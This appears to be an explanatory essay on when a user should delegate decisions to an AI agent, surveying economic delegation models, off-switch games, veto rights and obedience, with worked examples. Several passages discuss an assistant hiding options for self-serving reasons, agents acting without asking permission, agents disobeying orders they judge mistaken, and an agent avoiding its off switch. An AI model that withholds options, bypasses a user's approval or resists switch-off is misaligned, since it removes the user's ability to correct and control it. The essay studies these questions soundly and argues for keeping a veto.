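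These kinds of interference don't necessarily give the user false beliefs. A user who knows the assistant's policy can account for it and still judge the probabilities correctly, though with more uncertainty. This is why Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception. A user who doesn't know the policy can't make this adjustment, and may be unable to tell a helpful omission from a self-serving one.

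They also ran a simulation in which a user chose one of five products. Each product had two qualities with random values between 0 and 1, and its worth was the sum of the two. The user could see only the first quality. The assistant could see the second quality of some products, and could hide products so that the user wouldn't choose them.

When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more products it was best to hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the user knew about it. The best number to hide also depended on how reliably the user chose. When the user chose almost at random and the assistant could see the second quality of only two products, the best policy was to hide four of the five, in effect choosing for the user.

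## When should the user leave the decision to the agent?

The user could openly hand the whole choice over to the agent instead of letting it hide options from her. Whether she should depends on how much more the agent knows than she does and how far its aims differ from hers.

### Information against bias

Economists often study this trade-off with a simple model. The right choice is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a travel budget to spend on a hotel. Every value is equally likely, only the agent knows which is right, and the user's loss is the square of the error. If she decides without the agent, her best choice is 0.5, and she loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. An agent with a bias of *b* always chooses a number that is *b* too high, so she loses *b*². If her travel assistant has a bias of 0.2 towards expensive hotels, she loses 0.04 by delegating, about half of what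 she would lose on average by deciding without it. Delegating is better for any bias below about 0.29.

She could also ask for advice and keep the decision. But an agent that wants her to spend more has a reason to exaggerate, so she has a reason to discount what it tells her. With a bias of 0.2, it can credibly tell her only whether the right choice is above or below 0.1, and she then chooses 0.55 if it is above or 0.05 if it is below. When the right choice is exactly 0.1, the agent would like her to choose 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Or she could let the agent choose but set a spending limit.

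| Who decides, if the agent's bias is 0.2 | User's average loss |
|---|---|
| User alone | 0.083 |
| User, after hearing the agent's advice | 0.061 |
| Agent, with no limit | 0.040 |
| Agent, with a limit of 0.8 | 0.029 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating is better for the principal than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

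The averages in the table assume that the user knows how often each value occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who doesn't know this and wants to limit her worst possible loss. If she has to fix the list of permitted choices in advance, she should permit everything when the bias is at most 0.5, and otherwise permit only 0.5. She can do better by choosing the list partly at random. The best rule always permits a low default, never permits anything slightly above it, and sometimes permits a range of higher choices. With a bias of 0.5, this lowers her worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17.

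The rule leaves a gap above the default because a biased agent would otherwise always spend a little more. Under such a rule, a travel assistant could book the standard room or, on some trips, a much better one, but never one that is only slightly better, so it would upgrade only when the case for doing so was strong.

### Decisions that no instruction covers

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that the rewards designers choose for artificial agents will always have gaps, as contracts do, so a designer may not be able to fix every bias by changing the reward. They think somebody needs the authority to decide what happens in those gaps. In the economic theory they draw on, this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. If that is the agent, the principal may do best to sell the agent the whole firm. The equivalent for an artificial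 agent is a reward based on the wider results of its work. If Facebook could measure everything that users and advertisers value, for example, it could reward the program that selects its news feed for that instead of for clicks.

Gaps in an agent's instructions are less dangerous when the agent is human. If a vase appears in the path of a worker paid only to carry boxes across a room, the worker will walk around it, knowing that breaking it could bring a bill or a bad reputation. A robot rewarded only for carrying the boxes will knock the vase over. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase might be the right choice if it is worthless and the boxes contain equipment for an emergency ward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that agents will need some way to consult the laws and customs that people use to fill such gaps.

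Aghion and Tirole's model distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. A passenger who may overrule her car but can't see the traffic has only formal authority. In the model, an agent who expects the principal to intervene has less reason to gather information. The principal can therefore sometimes get a better-informed agent by staying uninformed herself, because the agent then knows that she won't interfere. This effect would apply to an artificial agent only if it had to decide how much effort to put into gathering information.

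### One kind of decision or every kind

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) compare agents by accuracy, value alignment and *reach*, meaning the decisions and options open to an agent. They ask when a user should be willing to hand over every possible decision, and when she should hand over only some.

Suppose that the user and the agent have the same values and the same options. She should then hand over every decision only if she *totally trusts* the agent. This means that for any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

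E[*X*, given that the agent expects at least *t*] ≥ *t*.

For example, a passenger can leave every decision to her car only if, on learning that the car estimates the back road will save at least ten minutes, she would expect that too. The same must hold for everything else the car could estimate, including how sick she will feel. A single exception rules out complete delegation, because some possible decision will depend on exactly that quantity.

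If the user's and the agent's values may differ, the condition for leaving every decision to the agent is stricter still. Whenever the user would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must have the same preference. Otherwise, there is a choice between two actions that she would rather make herself. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that leaving every decision to the agent requires near-perfect alignment.

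Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In their example, someone will offer the user a bet that costs *x* dollars and pays one dollar if it rains. She doesn't yet know *x*, and she thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%.

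| Price of the bet | She decides without the agent | The agent decides | She hears the agent's forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

The agent never does worse for her than she would do on her own, so she should let it handle bets on rain. But she doesn't totally trust it. At a price of 90 cents, it turns down a bet that she would accept if she had heard its forecast. The last column shows that she does best when she hears the forecast and then decides herself, so delegation makes most sense here if she has no time to listen.

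An agent's better information can make up for its different values, but not always. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and the user can open it or leave it closed. Opening it gives her 2 points on average, so without help she always opens it. An agent that can rule out one of the wrong values would raise her average to 2.33 if it shared her values. But suppose that opening the box gives the agent either 4 points more than she gets or 3 points fewer. It then sometimes opens the box when it should leave it closed, and sometimes does the reverse, so her average falls to 1.92. The agent's knowledge adds 0.33 points to her average but its different values subtract 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

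The user may still gain by leaving the decision to the agent if it has access to more options than she does. Herrmann and colleagues describe a user who can reach three boxes, worth an average of 0.67 points each with sensible choices, and an agent that can reach five, worth an average of 1.9 points each. She gains by delegating the choice even if the agent keeps one point per box for itself. Similarly, a purchasing assistant that searches 500 shops may be worth using even if it slightly favours shops that pay it commission. But wider access can also do harm, because an assistant that can spend all her savings can make worse choices than one that can spend only $50.

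The user also has to judge all this correctly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between an AI agent that relied on data about their choices and one that relied on a prompt. Most chose sensibly given their beliefs, with 82% picking the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the prompted agent believed, on average, that it was better, when it was actually worse.

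### When each party knows something

In the cases so far, the agent has known more than the user about the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the user and the agent each know something the other doesn't. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the user to approve or refuse. Both want exactly the same thing, and the user makes no reasoning mistakes.

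In the File Deletion game, a user wants her assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a program that suits only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
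| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, its question tells her nothing about the program. On version 1.0, running it would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Suppose instead that the assistant runs the older program without asking, and asks only about the newer one. She can now tell from the question that it has the newer program, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average is

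(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

An assistant that shares her goals completely may therefore do better by sometimes acting without permission, but only because its question gives her so little information. If it could also tell her which program it had, she would approve exactly the two matching combinations, for an average of 8/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the user without making either worse off.

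They also give a rule for the two extreme cases. One party's observations are *redundant* if they add no information about the situation once we know what the other party observed. This is conditional independence again, applied to who should decide. The agent can always wait for the user's approval if its own observations are redundant, and never needs to if the user's are.

Suppose a woman is crossing the street to her robotaxi and has not seen an oncoming car. The taxi has detected that car and everything she can see of the traffic. Her observations are therefore redundant for judging whether it is safe to keep walking, so the taxi should sound a warning without waiting for her approval. Once she is inside, the taxi can leave the heating to her, because she knows whether she feels cold and the taxi can't observe anything that would add to that knowledge.

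Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the agent consult her less. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the game, in which all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She approves on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run program A without asking and ask only about program B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two, which raises the average to 4/3. The assistant asks half as often because knowing that a question is always about program B is more useful to her now that she can tell the disastrous version 1.0 from the harmless 1.1.

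Better communication can also make the agent defer less. In one constructed example, letting the agent send one more kind of message changes it from always waiting for approval to almost never waiting. Informing the user better never makes the best joint result worse, but a designer can't assume it will keep the agent consulting its user.

These plans often depend on the user knowing what a question means. In Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors may have shown it that a bracket is broken, which the human operator can't see from the floor. To her, the job is worth 430 points on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she values the job at

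(0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 840) = 49.

Since this is above zero, she would approve the job even if the robot asked. Asking would lose 100 points and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and brings down the rack. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she will stop it when it asks. Her expected result is then (0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 100) = 271. Tong describes the same problem with a coding agent whose user can't read code. If the agent asked for approval before every change, its questions wouldn't warn the user of a problem, and the user could easily get into the habit of agreeing.

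### The case for keeping a veto

Garber and colleagues assume that the user and the agent have the same payoffs, that asking carries no penalty, and that there is only one decision to make. If the payoffs differ, an agent that acts alone can do much more harm.

Suppose that, on version 1.0, the older program also deletes photographs the user wanted to keep. That outcome is worth −3 to her, but the assistant still counts it as +3. If the assistant runs the older program without asking, her average falls from 7/4 to 1/4. If it always asks, she still gets 1, because she refuses everything on version 1.0. If losing the photographs makes the outcome worth −30 instead, her average when the assistant doesn't ask is −6.5. She should then insist on being asked if she thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the assistant has made this mistake.

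In this example, the right to refuse leaves her three-quarters of a point worse off when the assistant's reward is correct and 7.5 points better off when it isn't. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants, so an agent that avoids its off switch to maximise that function may be doing something the person would object to.

Economists have reached different conclusions about vetoes among people. According to Dessein, keeping a veto usually lowers the principal's expected utility unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that a veto can be better however much the two parties' preferences differ. This happens when the veto makes the agent drop poor proposals it would otherwise carry out, and such proposals are common enough. An artificial agent might also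 learn to drop poor proposals if training penalised it for those that users rejected.

A veto is useless if the agent ignores it, but an agent that obeys every order will also carry out mistaken ones. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. In their model, the agent learns what the user wants from her orders, then does what seems best for her, even if she ordered something else. If she sometimes makes mistakes, and the agent reasons correctly from an accurate model of her, this agent does better on average than one that always obeys.

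This advantage can disappear when the agent lacks some of the user's features. In simulations, agents with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent too many features rather than too few. But Bobu and colleagues wanted to leave out irrelevant features so that a robot would learn faster, so a designer may have to choose between faster learning and an agent that errs toward obedience.

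An agent can also test whether it is missing features. It obeys the user's first few orders, ten in the simulations, and checks separately for each one whether any weighting of its features would make that order the best choice. Suppose a passenger can take a fast, a medium or a slow route, and picks the medium one because it has no bends. If travel time is the car's only feature, no weight on it can explain her choice, because either the fastest or the slowest route would always score higher. If this happens often, the car should conclude that it lacks a feature and keep obeying her. In the simulations, agents that used this test did better when features were missing and just as well when none were.

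### Disagreeing about the sensors

A user may also overrule an agent that has the right goal and features because she doesn't believe its readings. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a rover that has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. It can measure a rock from a distance, but less reliably than from close up. The rover correctly treats its sensor as accurate, so it plans to measure every rock from where it stands. Its human partner thinks the sensor is poor and wants it to drive up to each rock. In the paper's model, the human takes over whenever they expect the improvement to outweigh the effort of stepping in.

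The same thing could happen in a car. Suppose a car and its passenger are in thick fog, and both initially put the chance that the road ahead is clear at 50%. The car treats its radar as 95% accurate, but the passenger thinks it is right only 60% of the time. After one reading of "clear", the car puts the chance at 95% and she puts it at 60%, so she takes the wheel. If she regards the readings as independent, each further reading of "clear" multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

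| Readings of "clear" | Passenger's estimate that the road is clear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 8 | 96% |

She needs eight readings to become as confident as the car was after one, and by then a gap in the traffic may have closed. If she thought the radar was no better than a coin toss, no number of readings would persuade her. The rover could likewise keep measuring each rock until its partner agreed, but this might take longer than driving to all of them. Çelikok and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the two sets of beliefs can be after each step. This limit depends on how informative the observations are, how wrong the human is about the sensor, and how much the situation changes at random. Since the rocks never change, the rover can bring the beliefs together only by taking more measurements.

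Settling the disagreement about the radar before the ride would be quicker. If the passenger saw that 95 of the last 100 such readings in fog had been correct, one new reading would be enough to convince her. The record would also show if she was right instead. Çelikok and colleagues make the machine correct in the rover example, but a real car can be overconfident about its sensors, and her intervention might then prevent a crash. If there is no time to settle the disagreement, the car can choose a slower speed that she will accept, which may be better than driving at the ideal speed until she takes over.

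### When asking is worth the trouble

Garber and colleagues leave out the burden that questions place on the user. One question may be a small burden, but a scheduling assistant could ask dozens a day. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, study household robots that act without instructions. They measure a robot's benefit as the value it adds minus any work it adds, compared with what would have happened without it. A wrong action counts against the robot because the user has to undo it.

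Patel and Chernova also found that the usual tests overstate this benefit, because the simulated people in them act as if the robot had done nothing. When they used a language model to simulate a person who adapts to what the robot does, earlier methods did much worse, and some created more work than they saved.

The choice between asking and acting depends on a simple comparison. Suppose a scheduling assistant wants to book a meeting. A correct booking saves the user 5 minutes, a wrong one costs her 15 minutes to undo, and answering a question takes her 1 minute. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, then on average

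- booking without asking saves (0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 15) = 1 minute
- asking first saves (0.8 × 5) − 1 = 3 minutes.

Acting without asking is better only when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the cost of undoing it, is less than the cost of asking. Here the assistant would have to be right more than 14 times in 15, or about 93% of the time. If it were buying her a nonrefundable plane ticket, and a mistake would cost her the equivalent of ten hours' work, it would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time.

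The assistant's estimate of its own accuracy matters as much as the accuracy itself. It may have perfect information about the fares and the user's calendar but no feature for her promise to be home for her daughter's birthday. It could then estimate its chance of a mistake at one in a thousand and buy the ticket, when a one-minute question would have revealed the promise.
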